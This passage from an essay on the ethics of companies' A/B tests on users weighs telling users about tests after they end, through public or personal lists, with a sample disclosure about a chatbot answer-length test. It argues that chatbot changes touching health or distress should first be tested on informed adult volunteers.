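A company can tell people about a test after it ends without affecting its results. It could publish a list of finished tests or show each user the ones they were in. A public list would help journalists and researchers spot worrying tests, but competitors would read it too, and at Microsoft's rate of 100,000 A/B tests a year, it would be too long for anyone to read in full. A personal list would be shorter and more useful, though the company might have to group trivial tests together.

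An entry for Maria might read: "In March, we gave half of our users shorter answers, chosen at random. You were in that half. People asked more follow-up questions, so we went back to longer ones." She would learn that she had been in a test and that the company had not chosen the shorter answers to suit her. She would also learn what the company found. A longer general explanation, like the slideshow for trial patients, might help her understand the next entry.

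If companies told users about tests afterwards, some would be angry to learn that they had paid for the worse version, and a few would want their money back. Users who know about earlier tests may also start to look for new ones and blame ordinary mistakes on them. Telling people afterwards comes too late for anyone who has already acted on bad advice, so it can't replace the other remedies where a test could do real harm.

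For most product tests, an opt-out setting like Firefox's, along with a list of the finished tests each user was in, would be a fair compromise. It would let people leave and find out what happened while barely distorting the results. But when a company changes how a chatbot handles health, distress or personal advice, it should start with adult volunteers who know what is changing, and ask them how they are doing. It should accept that it will learn less about other users until the new version passes this first test.
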